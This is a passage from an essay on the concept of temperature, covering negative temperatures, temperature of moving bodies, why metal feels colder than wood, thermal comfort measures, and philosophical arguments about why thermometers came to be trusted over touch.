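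Thomson's 1854 definition follows from this one. A reversible engine leaves the total entropy unchanged, so the entropy the hot body loses, $Q_1/T_1$, must equal the entropy the cold body gains, $Q_2/T_2$. Norsen points out that Boltzmann's definition explained the earlier ones and also applied where the kinetic definition did not. He takes this as evidence that physicists kept a single concept of temperature while they learned more about it.

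The modern unit of temperature rests on the same theory. Until 2019, the kelvin was defined as 1/273.16 of the temperature of water at its triple point, where ice, liquid and vapour exist together. Laboratories reproduced this point to better than a ten-thousandth of a degree in sealed quartz cells of pure, air-free water. In 2019 an international agreement fixed the Boltzmann constant instead, at exactly $1.380649 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. The triple point is now measured, and its value is still 273.16 kelvins to within about a ten-thousandth of a degree. The theory determines the spacing of temperatures on the scale, and the new definition fixes only the size of the degree.

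### Negative temperatures

The particles of a gas can always move faster, so extra energy always gives them more possible arrangements. But some systems have a maximum energy, such as ten nuclei in a magnetic field that can each be in a low-energy or a high-energy state. The table shows the number of arrangements of these nuclei at several energies.

| Nuclei in the high-energy state | Arrangements with exactly this energy | Arrangements with this energy or less |
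|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 120 | 176 |
| 5 | 252 | 638 |
| 7 | 120 | 968 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

Once more than half the nuclei are in the high-energy state, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements (middle column). Then dS/dE is negative, and so is T. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound described nuclei in this condition in 1951.

A body with a negative temperature is hotter than any body with a positive one. When it gives energy to an ordinary body, the number of arrangements rises in both, so heat always flows from the negative body to the positive one. As the nuclei gain energy, their temperature climbs from just above zero towards infinity, jumps to minus infinity halfway to their maximum energy, and then climbs towards zero from below. A body at −1 kelvin is therefore hotter than one at −100 kelvin, and both are hotter than one at a million kelvin.

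When negative temperatures are included, the numbers on the Kelvin scale no longer run from colder to hotter, which is a basic requirement of a temperature scale. The quantity −1/T does keep the order, because it rises steadily as a body gets hotter. Thomson's 1848 scale cannot represent bodies with negative temperatures at all, because it uses the logarithm of T, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Physicists chose T for its simplicity in cases where it was always positive.

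Some physicists think the mistake lies in the definition of entropy. Dunkel and Hilbert (2013), in *Inconsistent thermostatistics and negative absolute temperatures*, argue for a definition that J. Willard Gibbs gave in 1902. This definition uses the number of arrangements with the given energy or less, shown in the last column of the table. That number never falls as energy rises, so the temperature is never negative.

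Dunkel and Hilbert show that for an isolated system only Gibbs's entropy exactly satisfies the basic equations of thermodynamics. One of their examples is a single quantum particle in a one-dimensional box of length L. The particle's energy E falls as the box gets longer, so the particle pushes the walls outwards with a force of 2E/L. Gibbs's entropy gives this result, while Boltzmann's gives −2E/L, as if the particle were pulling the walls inwards.

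Baldovin and colleagues prefer Boltzmann's entropy because it explains why two bodies in contact reach the same temperature, which Gibbs's does not always do. Suppose seven of the ten nuclei are in the high-energy state, and the ten can exchange energy with a second group of twenty, of which fourteen are in that state. On average no energy passes between the groups, since 70 per cent of the nuclei in each are in the high-energy state. The groups' Boltzmann temperatures are nearly equal, but the Gibbs temperature of the larger group is more than three times that of the smaller.

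For an ordinary gas with many molecules, the two definitions give practically the same temperature. Boltzmann's definition fails for a single particle in a box, but this is not very worrying because nobody needs to know the temperature of a single particle. The failure of Gibbs's definition gets worse as the groups of nuclei get larger. This seems a good reason to prefer Boltzmann's definition for large systems, at least if you think bodies in thermal equilibrium should have the same temperature. Dunkel and Hilbert can reply that most nuclei stay in the high-energy state only while isolated from ordinary matter, so the equations for isolated systems matter more than what happens on contact.

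Recent work mostly takes negative temperatures for granted. *Spatio-temporal equilibrium thermodynamics of guided optical waves at positive and negative temperatures* (2025) calls the concept "now broadly accepted" and cites experiments with nuclei, cold atoms and light. In *Superfluid-Mott transition in a frustrated triangular optical lattice*, Hasan, Donini and colleagues (2025) held about 100,000 potassium atoms in a lattice made of laser light and used a negative temperature to keep them in the highest-energy states of an energy band. This avoided the heating that some other methods cause. The team found that superfluid order in these states broke down at interactions 2.7 times weaker than usual.

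These experiments show that negative temperatures are useful, but they do not settle which entropy is right. Experimenters often find a temperature by fitting a curve to the energies of the particles. Dunkel and Hilbert accept that such a fit can give a negative number, but say this number is Boltzmann's temperature, not the absolute temperature. *An Extended Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2025) uses Boltzmann's definition but notes that it is not the only one.

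Bauer (2026), in *Work extraction from a single negative-temperature bath*, still describes the debate as "vivid". Ordinarily, an engine that returns to its starting state cannot turn heat from a single source entirely into work, but it can if the source has a negative temperature. Bauer reports that Henning Struchtrup avoids this exception to the usual law by denying that negative temperatures are real. Bauer accepts them and instead avoids the exception by assigning a temperature to the machine that collects the work. In his simulations, machines with 50 energy levels climbed towards the top level when in contact with a negative-temperature source. He interprets this as heat flowing from a hotter body to a colder one, as the usual law requires.

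### The temperature of a moving body

In relativity, the length of a moving body and the rate of a moving clock depend on who measures them, and it is natural to ask whether temperature does too. Physicists have given three main answers, which depend on the factor

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, γ is 1.25. For a body that has a temperature of 300 kelvins according to someone moving with it, the answers are:

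| Rule | Main proponents | Temperature of the moving body |
|---|---|---|
| T/γ | Planck and Einstein, from 1907 | 240 kelvins |
| γT | Ott, 1963 | 375 kelvins |
| T | Landsberg, late 1960s | 300 kelvins |

Chua explains how the first two rules come from different ways of extending Carnot's engine. In relativity, a moving body that takes in heat gains mass, so it needs a push to keep its speed. Planck and Einstein counted this push as work, which leaves less of the energy to count as heat and makes the temperature lower. Ott, and Einstein himself in later letters, saw no reason for the extra work, because the engine exchanges heat while moving with the body. The energy then counts as heat, and the temperature is higher. Landsberg proposed reading a thermometer that travels with the body, which gives the ordinary temperature. Chua objects that Landsberg thereby avoids extending the concept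 to moving bodies.

Radiation adds to the difficulty because a moving body's light looks hotter from the front and cooler from behind. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the body in the table would look like a source at 600 kelvins from straight ahead and 150 kelvins from straight behind. Astronomers see a much weaker version of this effect in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the universe, because the Earth is moving through it. *Lorentz Transformation of the Energy Spectrum of the Equilibrium State* (2024) points out that none of the three rules gives a temperature that varies with direction, and recommends replacing the single number with a quantity that has four components.

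Chua argues that temperature was a well-founded concept because engines, thermometers, the motion of molecules and radiation all led to the same quantity. They do not all do so for moving bodies, so he concludes that the classical concept "falls apart". Physicists might then stop speaking of a moving body's temperature, as they gave up the idea that two distant events are simultaneous for everyone. Or they might keep several concepts of temperature and say which one they mean.

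Wallace (2023), in *On relativistic thermodynamics*, replies that thermodynamics already has an answer. Temperature is the rate at which energy changes with entropy while all other conserved quantities stay the same, and for a moving body these include momentum. In units where the speed of light is 1, a body's energy U, momentum p and rest mass M satisfy

$$U^2 = M^2 + p^2.$$

If the momentum p stays constant, a small change dM in rest mass changes the energy U by only dM/γ, and the temperature is T/γ. If the velocity stays constant instead, U = γM, and the same calculation gives γT. Wallace agrees that γT is useful, as is the temperature a body has at rest, which astronomers usually mean by "temperature". But he thinks calling either one "temperature" just changes the definition.

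Wallace shows that his rule is consistent, even though it implies that each of two bodies moving past each other is colder than the other. If an observer moving with one body sees it transfer energy but no momentum, an observer moving with the other sees it transfer momentum as well, but both agree on how much the entropy changes. He concedes that his definition has limited practical use because observers disagree about which transfers involve energy alone.

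Wallace makes a strong case that the standard definition of temperature has a single consequence for moving bodies. This does not fully answer Chua, who asks whether the quantity so defined still does everything that temperature does for a body at rest. That quantity does not predict what a travelling thermometer reads or how hot the body looks from every side.

The dispute continues. Pouryazdan and Vakili (2026), in *Relativistic transformation of temperature revisited*, describe the three rules as still "mutually inconsistent" and propose to infer temperature from the amount of energy in a given volume. For radiation, this gives

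$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\left[\gamma^2\left(1 + \frac{v^2}{3c^2}\right)\right]^{1/4}.$$

At 60 per cent of the speed of light, radiation at 300 kelvins would have a temperature of about 345 kelvins, which matches none of the three rules. Pouryazdan and Vakili take the increase as support for Ott's view. But motion always increases the energy in a given volume, so their definition necessarily makes moving radiation hotter. Someone who thinks that energy of motion should not count towards temperature has no reason to accept that definition.

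Gravity causes a related problem even for bodies at rest. In general relativity, parts of a system at different heights can be in thermal equilibrium and still have different temperatures, which conflicts with the classical rule that equilibrium means equal temperature. In *The Toll of the Tolman Effect*, Chua and Callender (2025) trace the problem to clocks running at different rates at different heights, and suggest defining temperature only in relation to local clocks.

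Chua (2026), in *Putting Pressure Under Pressure*, argues that the concept of pressure breaks down for moving bodies too. He leaves open how to describe such cases. Perhaps there was one concept of temperature, which does not apply to moving bodies. Or perhaps there were several all along, and nobody noticed because they gave the same values for the bodies people had measured.

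## Why touch and the thermometer disagree

The metal leg of a table feels colder than its wooden top, although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Similarly, Fowler notes in *Heat I* that anyone judging by touch alone would probably deny that wool and metal at 0°C were equally cold.

### Metal and wood in the same room

Skin is usually warmer than the things around it, so it loses heat to whatever it touches. It loses heat faster to a material with high thermal conductivity, which carries heat away from the surface, or high heat capacity, which absorbs a lot of heat before the material warms up. The square root of the product of these two properties, written e here, measures how readily the material exchanges heat.

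Suppose skin with value $e_1$ and temperature $T_1$ touches an object with value $e_2$ and temperature $T_2$, and the surface between them settles at temperature T. Heat leaves the skin at a rate proportional to $e_1(T_1 - T)$ and enters the object at a rate proportional to $e_2(T - T_2)$. These rates must be equal, which gives

$$T = \frac{e_1T_1 + e_2T_2}{e_1 + e_2}.$$

The contact temperature is therefore an average of the two starting temperatures, and the material with the higher e counts for more. Ho (2017), in *Material recognition based on thermal cues*, gives e as 1,170 for skin and 24,000 for aluminium, in J m⁻² s⁻½ K⁻¹. Osawa, Kase and colleagues (2021), in *Material Classification Using Active Temperature Controllable Robotic Gripper*, use 367 for wood. For skin at 34°C and objects at 20°C, the contact temperatures are

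$$\frac{1170 \times 34 + 24000 \times 20}{1170 + 24000} \approx 20.7°\text{C} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1170 \times 34 + 367 \times 20}{1170 + 367} \approx 30.7°\text{C}.$$

The aluminium cools the surface of the skin by about 13 degrees and the wood cools it by about 3. The nerve endings that respond to cold lie in the skin, so the two objects feel very different. The same calculation for other starting temperatures gives this table:

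| Temperature of both objects | Skin touching aluminium | Skin touching wood |
|---|---|---|
| −10°C | −8.0°C | 23.5°C |
| 20°C | 20.7°C | 30.7°C |
| 34°C | 34.0°C | 34.0°C |
| 80°C | 77.9°C | 45.0°C |

The last row roughly matches conditions in a sauna. *Cold and heavy* notes that metal feels burning hot there and wood does not. In the 1920s the psychologist David Katz found that people ranked room-temperature materials in almost the same order, with metals at the cold end and fabrics at the warm end. The order reverses when the materials are warmer than the skin.

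By the formula, wood would have to be at about −22°C to chill the skin as much, at first, as aluminium at 20°C. An ice cube melts faster on metal than on wood in the same room, so even without a thermometer people can see that something is wrong with the idea that the metal is colder.

The formula is only a first approximation. It treats skin as a thick slab with no internal source of heat, in perfect contact with the object, and it implies that the surface reaches its new temperature instantly. Real skin takes some seconds to cool, and Ho estimates that the approximation holds for less than about three seconds. After that, blood warms the skin from within. On foam, which absorbs little heat, the skin soon starts to get warmer again. A thermometer left against the metal table leg reaches the metal's temperature, but a hand does not, because blood keeps warming it.

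The disagreement between touch and the thermometer carries information about what things are made of. Osawa and colleagues built a robotic gripper that could be warmer or cooler than the object it held, and trained a neural network to identify materials from how the gripper's temperature changed over ten seconds. When the gripper and the object started at the same temperature, the network identified one of three materials correctly 33 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. With a difference of 5 degrees it was right 67 per cent of the time, and with 10 degrees or more it was always right. People also need a temperature difference to tell materials apart by warmth, and Ho points out that they could not do so if they sensed only the temperature of objects.

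### Why the two hands disagree

The difference between what Locke's two hands feel comes from adaptation, the fading of a response to a steady stimulus, and not from materials, since both hands are in the same water. A bath likewise feels less hot soon after someone gets in, even if the water stays at the same temperature. While the skin stays between about 30°C and 36°C, a person may not notice it change by 4 or 5 degrees if it changes by less than a tenth of a degree per second.

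Some nerve endings respond to warmth and others to cold. Both fire at a rate that depends on skin temperature, but a sudden change produces an extra burst. When the hand from the hot bowl enters lukewarm water, its skin cools and the cold receptors fire strongly. The other hand's warm receptors also fire strongly, because its skin is warming.

*Making Sense of Temperature in Early Psychophysics* (Christensen, 2014) describes an 1846 experiment in which the German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber separated these two effects. He held his hand in water at 12.5°C for a minute and then moved it to water at 18°C. The warmer water felt warm for several seconds, while his skin was warming up, and then felt cold for as long as he kept his hand there.

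Adaptation misleads people most when an object is close to skin temperature, as lukewarm water is. In an experiment by Tritsch that Ho reports, people adapted each hand to a different temperature, felt an object with one hand, and tried to find a matching temperature with the other. They did this accurately when the object was much hotter or colder than skin, but made errors when it was close to skin temperature.

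Touch is very good at detecting changes in temperature. People can tell apart two brief coolings at the base of the thumb that differ by only 0.02 to 0.07 of a degree. But touch is less reliable for measuring temperature itself, and adaptation is not the only reason. Sensitivity varies over the body, and the lips are among the most sensitive parts and the feet among the least. Cold receptors fire fastest when the skin is at about 23–28°C and more slowly when it is warmer or colder, so one rate of firing can correspond to two temperatures, according to teaching slides from UCSD.

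In *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states* (1996), the philosopher Kathleen Akins argues that senses such as touch are "narcissistic", meaning that they respond to the world according to the animal's interests rather than simply recording it. An animal needs to know quickly that its skin is losing heat, but it may have little use for the temperature of whatever is cooling it. Other philosophers reply that a sense can be about temperature even if it is selective and sometimes wrong.

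Nerve cells respond to temperature through ion channels, proteins in the cell's outer membrane that open and let charged particles through. In laboratory tests, a channel called TRPM8 starts to open below roughly 26°C, and another, TRPV1, opens above about 43°C. Menthol, which is found in mint, makes TRPM8 open at higher temperatures, including the normal temperature of the mouth, so mint feels cool without cooling the mouth. Capsaicin, from chilli peppers, opens TRPV1 in a similar way and feels hot.

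### Measures of felt warmth

The everyday concept of warmth developed into two concepts, as Stuart Armstrong has remarked, and the one that stayed closer to sensation is still useful. In *Engineering Evaluation of Tactile Warmth for Wood*, Obata, Takeuchi and colleagues (2002) recommend wood for outdoor handrails because metal ones are too hot to touch in summer and too cold in winter. Anyone choosing between the two materials needs to know how the rail will feel, and they can't judge that from its temperature alone, because wood and metal rails would be at the same temperature, at least in the shade.

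Wind chill is the best-known measure of this kind. Wind cools a face because it strips away the layer of air that the skin has warmed. The explorers Paul Siple and Charles Passel measured the effect in Antarctica in 1941 by timing how long water in a plastic cylinder took to freeze. In 2001 the United States and Canada adopted a new formula, partly based on trials in which twelve volunteers walked on a treadmill in a cold wind tunnel with sensors on their faces. For a temperature T in degrees Celsius and a wind speed V in kilometres per hour, the wind chill is

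$$W = 13.12 + 0.6215T - 11.37V^{0.16} + 0.3965TV^{0.16}.$$

At −10°C in a wind of 30 kilometres per hour, the wind chill index W is about −20, which means a bare face loses heat about as fast as it would at −20°C in nearly still air. A dry thermometer in the same wind still reads −10°C, and the wind cannot cool a parked car below that.

The heat index is a similar measure for humid weather. Sweat cools the skin by evaporating, and it evaporates more slowly in humid air. The US National Weather Service's formula gives a heat index of about 106°F when the air is 90°F with 70 per cent humidity.

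Both of these measures estimate how the body exchanges heat with its surroundings. Thermal-comfort scales start from what people say they feel. The most widely used one comes from the Danish engineer Povl Ole Fanger, who published it in 1970. It draws on experiments in which more than a thousand people, mostly students, sat for hours in rooms with controlled temperature and humidity. From time to time they described how they felt by choosing a point on a scale:

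| Cold | Cool | Slightly cool | Neutral | Slightly warm | Warm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |

Fanger then looked for a physical quantity that would predict the average vote. He calculated the difference, L, between the heat a body produces and the heat it would lose if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. If M is the heat the body produces, and both are in watts per square metre of skin, the predicted average is

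$$\text{vote} = (0.303e^{-0.036M} + 0.028)L,$$

where e is now the base of natural logarithms. An office worker produces about 70 watts per square metre, so the number in brackets is about 0.052, and a surplus of 19 watts per square metre moves the predicted vote one step towards "hot".

Fanger's method implies that about 5 per cent of people will be dissatisfied even when the predicted average vote is exactly neutral. It is much worse at predicting how an individual will feel. In 2019 Toby Cheung, Stefano Schiavon and colleagues compared its predictions with a large international collection of votes from real buildings and found that it gave the right point on the scale only about a third of the time.

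Part of the reason is that the calculation leaves out so much. *Temperature & Temperament* (Rohles, 2009) lists the six variables that engineers usually consider: air temperature, humidity, radiant heat, air movement, activity and clothing. The list omits how long someone has been in the room, the time of year, age, what the person is used to and what they prefer. Most models also assume steady, uniform conditions. Zhang (2003), in *Human Thermal Sensation and Comfort in Transient and Non-Uniform Thermal Environments*, therefore ran 109 tests that heated or cooled one part of a person's body separately from the rest.

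The seven votes are ordered, but they don't show that the step from "neutral" to "slightly warm" is as large as the step from "warm" to "hot". Averaging them treats the steps as equal. This is the spacing problem again, and no equivalent of Regnault's air thermometer has solved it here. According to Christensen, the philosopher Ernst Cassirer raised a more general objection in 1910, that Weber's kind of experiment measured only the objects people related their sensations to, not the sensations themselves.

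Obata and colleagues came closer to linking reports of warmth to a single physical cause. They calculated the contact temperature for each wood in an earlier study, in which a panel had rated how warm the woods felt. The ratings rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the difference between the contact temperature and the temperature of the wood. When some samples were cut across the grain and others along it, ranking the woods by thermal conductivity alone sometimes gave the wrong order, but ranking them by thermal effusivity (e) gave the right one. The panel had not rated any metals, so when Obata and colleagues apply their measure to steel and copper, they rely on the physics of contact and the common experience that metal feels cold.

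### Whether touch was mistaken

Chang asks how people could let instruments "augment and even correct sensation" when they had trusted the instruments because they agreed with it. His answer is the principle of respect. Norsen replies in a footnote that there was nothing to correct, because "it was never that the sensations of hot and cold were mistaken". Felt warmth depends on temperature, but also on the material and texture of the object, any movement of air or water, and the warmth of the person's own body.

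Norsen compares temperature to hue, one of the ways colours differ. Most people can see that a pale blue and a deep blue have the same hue and differ in some other way. Touch does not separate the causes of a sensation like this. Aluminium at about 30°C and wood at 20°C cool the skin equally at first, so that first sensation doesn't show which is colder. Norsen concludes that people needed an instrument before they could form the concept of temperature, so their earlier sensations could hardly have been wrong about it.

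In a Latin treatise of 1834, Weber wrote that the organ of touch first perceives heat or cold, and that people then estimate the object's temperature. By 1846 he had dropped the second step and wrote that people often fail to perceive temperature correctly. If we keep the two steps separate, Norsen can be right that the sensation is not an error, and Chang can be right that the thermometer corrects something, because it corrects the estimate.

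In the two-hands case, each sensation is good evidence of what is happening to that hand. But a parent who comes in from the snow and tests a baby's bath with a cold hand wants to know about the water, and will think it hotter than it is. A thermometer corrects that mistake. Pointing out that the sensation had several causes does little to defend the parent's judgement, since only one of them was in the bath.

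Norsen's account does better with metal and wood, because people are feeling a real difference between the two objects. Someone who says that the metal feels colder is right, and has learned something about it that a thermometer would not show. They go wrong only if they infer something further, for example that the metal would keep a drink cooler than the wood would. Similarly, the intuition about the headaches might be a single response to both total benefit and other real features of the case, such as how much the worst-off person stands to lose.

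Deciding what to wear is the clearest case for treating felt warmth and temperature separately. If someone feels frozen in a strong wind at −10°C, their discomfort is a better guide to the coat they need than the thermometer is. Wind chill is better still, because they can look it up before going out. But felt warmth can also be a poor guide to heat loss. Alcohol widens the blood vessels in the skin, so a person who has been drinking in the cold may feel warmer while losing heat faster.

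Menthol is a harder case for Norsen because it produces a cool feeling when nothing is getting colder, whereas the warm and cool feelings in Locke's two hands at least correspond to skin that is warming or cooling. Norsen could add menthol to the list of causes and say that the sensation is still not mistaken. But if anything that causes a sensation counts as part of what it registers, no sensation could ever be mistaken, and never being mistaken would no longer be much to touch's credit.

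The same reasoning would excuse the early thermoscopes, since one could say they were never wrong and simply registered a mixture of warmth and atmospheric pressure. Nobody found this satisfactory, because people were using them to find out about warmth. Norsen's distinction explains why touch and the thermoscope disagreed about caves and well water, but not why people were entitled to think that the thermoscope, which also responded to several causes, was the better guide to temperature.

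## Checks that justified trusting the thermometer over touch

The early thermoscope responded to atmospheric pressure as well as warmth, so evidence that touch could mislead people was not enough to justify trusting the instrument instead. Six checks from the history of thermometry could justify preferring a new measure to a feeling. Chang requires agreement with feeling in most clear cases, Regnault required agreement between instruments of one type, and Carnap wanted an exact concept to appear in many laws. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) treats agreement between independent methods as a mark of successful measurement. The last two checks are inferences from the history. Conflicts between the measure and the feeling should have an explanation, and the measure should suit the purpose it is used for.

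### Agreement with feeling and between instruments

A measure of warmth has to agree with touch in clear cases, such as hot kettles and snowballs, or nobody would have reason to think it measured warmth. A barometer fails this check, because its mercury stands at almost the same height beside a fire as beside a block of ice. Thermoscopes passed it before anyone used them to correct touch, because people had learned by touch how the water's movement related to warmth.

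Instruments of one type must also agree with one another. Wedgwood's clay failed this test when pieces from different batches gave different readings for melting silver. Such a failure is hard to explain away. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with other assumptions. When De Luc's thermometers missed the calculated temperature of a mixture, defenders could blame his assumption about the specific heat of water, but they had almost no other assumption to blame when two of Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed in the same bath. According to NYU, Chang calls this approach "minimalist overdetermination", which means determining one quantity several times with as few extra assumptions as possible.

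Agreement between thermometers of the same type proves much less than disagreement, because they can share a fault, as Gmelin's did when their mercury froze. Sagredo's three thermoscopes passed a rough test of agreement in the 1610s, but nobody showed strict agreement at high temperatures until Regnault tested air thermometers in the 1840s.

Methods are independent when they rely on different assumptions, and agreement between them guards against shared faults. Chang's overlap requirement, that old and new standards should agree where both work, is one version of this check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an experiment that uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The test seems circular because the thermometer itself relies on mercury expanding, but the experimenter can first compare it with a constant-volume gas thermometer, which relies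 on pressure instead.

Wedgwood's conversion to Fahrenheit failed this check, since every other method gave a far lower melting point for silver. Thermometers did not pass it convincingly until 1837, when Pouillet compared an air thermometer, an alcohol thermometer and a thermocouple in extreme cold. By then people had been using thermometers to overrule touch for more than two hundred years.

### Laws, explanations and purposes

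The simplest way for a quantity to fail Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness is to appear in no general laws, as with the psychological quantities he mentioned.

A quantity can also appear to pass a check because investigators adjust their measurements to fit a law. In an argument summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kuhn gave the example of Dalton's law that elements combine in whole-number proportions. The law at first conflicted with some of the best measurements, and chemists improved their methods by assuming it was true. They may have been right to do so, but the improved results were then not a fully independent test of the law.

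Predictions of something new are better evidence, because nobody can have adjusted the measurements to fit them. In 1849 James Thomson, William's brother, used Carnot's theory to predict that pressure would slightly lower the melting point of ice. William measured the effect the following year. Kinetic theory also had a consequence that chemists could check by other means. For N molecules of gas at pressure P in a volume V,

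$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3}N \times (\text{average kinetic energy of a molecule}).$$

If temperature fixes the average kinetic energy, two gases with the same pressure, volume and temperature must contain the same number of molecules. This is Avogadro's hypothesis. This derivation of it came in the middle of the nineteenth century, and Norsen notes that strong independent evidence for the hypothesis was starting to appear at about the same time. Laws involving temperature are older, going back at least to Black's work on mixtures around 1760.

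When a measure conflicts with a feeling, we should be able to explain why they conflict, beyond claiming that the feeling is wrong. This check fails if the only evidence against the feeling is the reading it contradicts. A good explanation also predicts where else the two will conflict. For example, the theory that skin responds to the flow of heat correctly predicts that metal will feel colder than wood in a cool room and hotter than wood in a sauna.

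Looking for an explanation can also vindicate the feeling. If Gmelin had asked why the cold felt mild on a day when the mercury in his barometer froze, he might have found the fault in his thermometer. Early users of thermoscopes could explain some conflicts between touch and instrument, since three bowls of water are enough to show that the state of the hand affects what it feels. Weber's experiments on adaptation did not come until the nineteenth century. Norsen reports that Maxwell, in his later *Theory of Heat*, listed the object's texture, the hand's temperature and the person's health among the causes that affect a judgement by touch.

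The final check is whether the measure suits the purpose, since one that passes all the other checks may still be wrong for a particular question. A landlord who answers complaints about a cold, draughty room by pointing to a thermometer fails this check. The reading may be correct, but the tenants are complaining about how cold they feel. The thermoscope suited questions about well water from the start, but engineers needed other measures for comfort, such as wind chill, or had to ask people how they felt.

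### Whether early trust was justified

People did not start trusting thermometers over touch all at once. Sagredo did so in 1615, but more than a century later Fowler still used the hottest water a hand could bear as the top of his scale. This table takes Sagredo's letter about the wells as the starting point:

| Check | Had thermometers passed it by 1615? |
|---|---|
| Agrees with feeling in clear cases | Yes |
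| Instruments of one type agree | Roughly; strictly, for air thermometers, in the 1840s |
| Independent methods agree | No; 1837 |
| Appears in laws that predict new things | No; laws by about 1760, new predictions from 1849 |
| Conflicts with feeling have an explanation | Partly; much better from the 1840s |
| Suits the purpose | Yes for comparing wells; no for judging comfort |

Whether it was reasonable to trust early thermometers depends on what people concluded from them. Sagredo's conclusion about the wells required only an instrument that responded to warmth regardless of the state of his hand. He had two years of records, so his confidence seems reasonable, although he didn't know why his instruments sometimes disagreed.

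Gmelin's claim that the air had reached −120°F needed much more support. It depended on the size of the degrees and on mercury behaving normally at cold temperatures nobody had studied. His thermometer had passed the same early checks as Sagredo's instruments, but those checks gave him little reason to trust it so far below ordinary temperatures.

Claims about the size of degrees remained hard to justify even after Thomson defined temperature by heat engines. Skow (2011), in *Does Temperature have a Metric Structure?*, argues that before statistical mechanics derived the behaviour of heat from the possible arrangements of particles, physicists had only weak reasons to think that temperature was more than an order from colder to hotter. Thomson's definition makes the ratio between two numbers on his scale equal to a ratio between two amounts of heat. The amounts of heat do stand in that ratio,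 but this does not show that the temperatures do.

The best argument against Skow comes from entropy. In thermodynamics, physicists calculate a change in entropy by dividing each small amount of heat dQ by the Kelvin temperature T at which a body absorbs it. If only the Kelvin scale and its multiples made this calculation work, that would be a reason to think they captured the real structure of temperature. Skow replies with another scale, on which the temperature is τ = −1/T. It puts bodies in the same order and gives the same entropy, by multiplication instead of division:

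$$\Delta S = \int \frac{dQ}{T} = -\int \tau \, dQ.$$

On the Kelvin scale, 300 is halfway between 200 and 400, but on Skow's scale, the gap from 200 to 300 kelvins is twice as large as the gap from 300 to 400. Skow accepts that the laws of thermodynamics look simple on the Kelvin scale, but thinks this is weak evidence, partly because they may look just as simple on his scale.

Skow thinks statistical mechanics provides the missing reason. It defines temperature by how energy changes with entropy, and it is meaningful to say that one body has twice the energy or twice the entropy of another. Norsen also holds that numbered thermometers showed only the order of temperatures until physicists had a molecular theory. But he thinks the kinetic theory of the 1860s was enough, whereas Skow denies that temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules.

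If Skow is right, people trusted the spacing of degrees long before they had a strong reason to. This does not undermine Sagredo's conclusion about the wells, or most other early corrections of touch, because those depended only on the thermometer putting temperatures in the right order.

### What passing the checks shows

Philosophers who agree that thermometers improved disagree about what the improvement consists in. Chang is a coherentist. Coherentists usually think that beliefs support one another rather than rest on a foundation that needs no support. Chang defends coherentism mainly as an account of progress. In passages quoted by NYU, he says that truth may be the ultimate aim of science but "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement". Nobody can compare a thermometer's readings directly with the true temperatures, but people can tell whether a new thermometer is more consistent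 than the old one or works over a wider range.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. In enrichment, people add something to the system they started with, as they did when they put numbers on thermoscopes. In self-correction, they use the system to change part of it. For example, Chang can see well enough through his scratched glasses to notice the scratches. This account explains how progress is possible without a secure starting point, but not why methods as different as a thermocouple and a column of alcohol should agree.

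The LessWrong post *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* proposes that if the readings of several different instruments rise and fall together, the instruments are probably responding to the same property, and people can learn more about that property by studying its other effects. The post acknowledges that the instruments could instead be responding to separate properties that happen to go together in the cases people have tried. The evidence for a single property is stronger when the instruments differ more and agree over a wider range.

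Isaac thinks a stronger conclusion is possible. He counts a measurement as successful only if it is precise, meaning that repeating it gives nearly the same number, and agrees with measurements that rest on different assumptions. One of his examples is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, a standard quantity of a substance. Jean Perrin found it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of one electron and divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by it. The Brownian motion that Perrin used as evidence was only a source of error in Millikan's measurement. Early measurements by different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 1911 Millikan had measured the constant to four significant figures, and by 2014 physicists had measured it to at least nine.

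Isaac contrasts this with classification. Astronomers could redraw the boundary of "planet" to exclude Pluto, but physicists can't redraw the number line to bring two distant measurements together. Measurements converge only if what they measure is stable. He concludes that successful measurement reveals "fixed points", meaning any stable features of the world that stand in definite numerical relations, such as the freezing point of oxygen. He calls this view fixed-point realism, and thinks the fixed points would survive even if physicists completely changed their theory of temperature.

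Chang claims that scientists had to "manufacture" their fixed points for thermometers, but this does not seem to undermine trust in the thermometer. Isaac replies that the scientists' choices of vessel and thermometer position could succeed only because nature was stable under the chosen conditions. Isaac seems right, since no choice of conditions would have made butter melt at a single temperature.

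Isaac makes a similar reply about international atomic time, which is a weighted average of many clocks that gives more weight to those that fitted earlier averages well. The philosopher Eran Tal infers that the stability of this average is first of all evidence about how the instruments behave, not about a regularity in nature. Isaac answers that no weighting could make erratic clocks agree so precisely, and that their operators also check them against caesium atoms.

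Isaac is less convincing about distances. He holds that the pattern of distances between fixed points, including absolute zero, exists independently of human practices. But the distance from freezing to absolute zero is finite on Thomson's 1854 scale and infinite on his 1848 scale, and precise measurements on one scale convert into precise measurements on the other. Agreement between methods supports the claim that the stable points exist, but not the claim that one set of distances between them is correct.

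A conventionalist takes this freedom to choose a scale as the main lesson. The physicist Ernst Mach argued in 1896 that before people choose a standard fluid, there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly. Henri Poincaré similarly said that scientists count two durations as equal by whatever rule gives the simplest description of nature. A conventionalist can still argue this way about temperature in statistical mechanics, which gives meaning to both T and 1/T, because physicists can do the same calculations with either. The temperature halfway between 200 and 400 kelvins is 300 if they average T, but about 267 if they average 1/T.

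The usual reply to conventionalists, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that they make the choice of standard look arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists choose standards partly for empirical reasons and replace them when they find better ones. Conventionalism is most plausible about the spacing of degrees and much less plausible about the order from colder to hotter, because a scale that ranked ice as hotter than boiling water would not measure warmth at all.

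### Thermometry as a selected example

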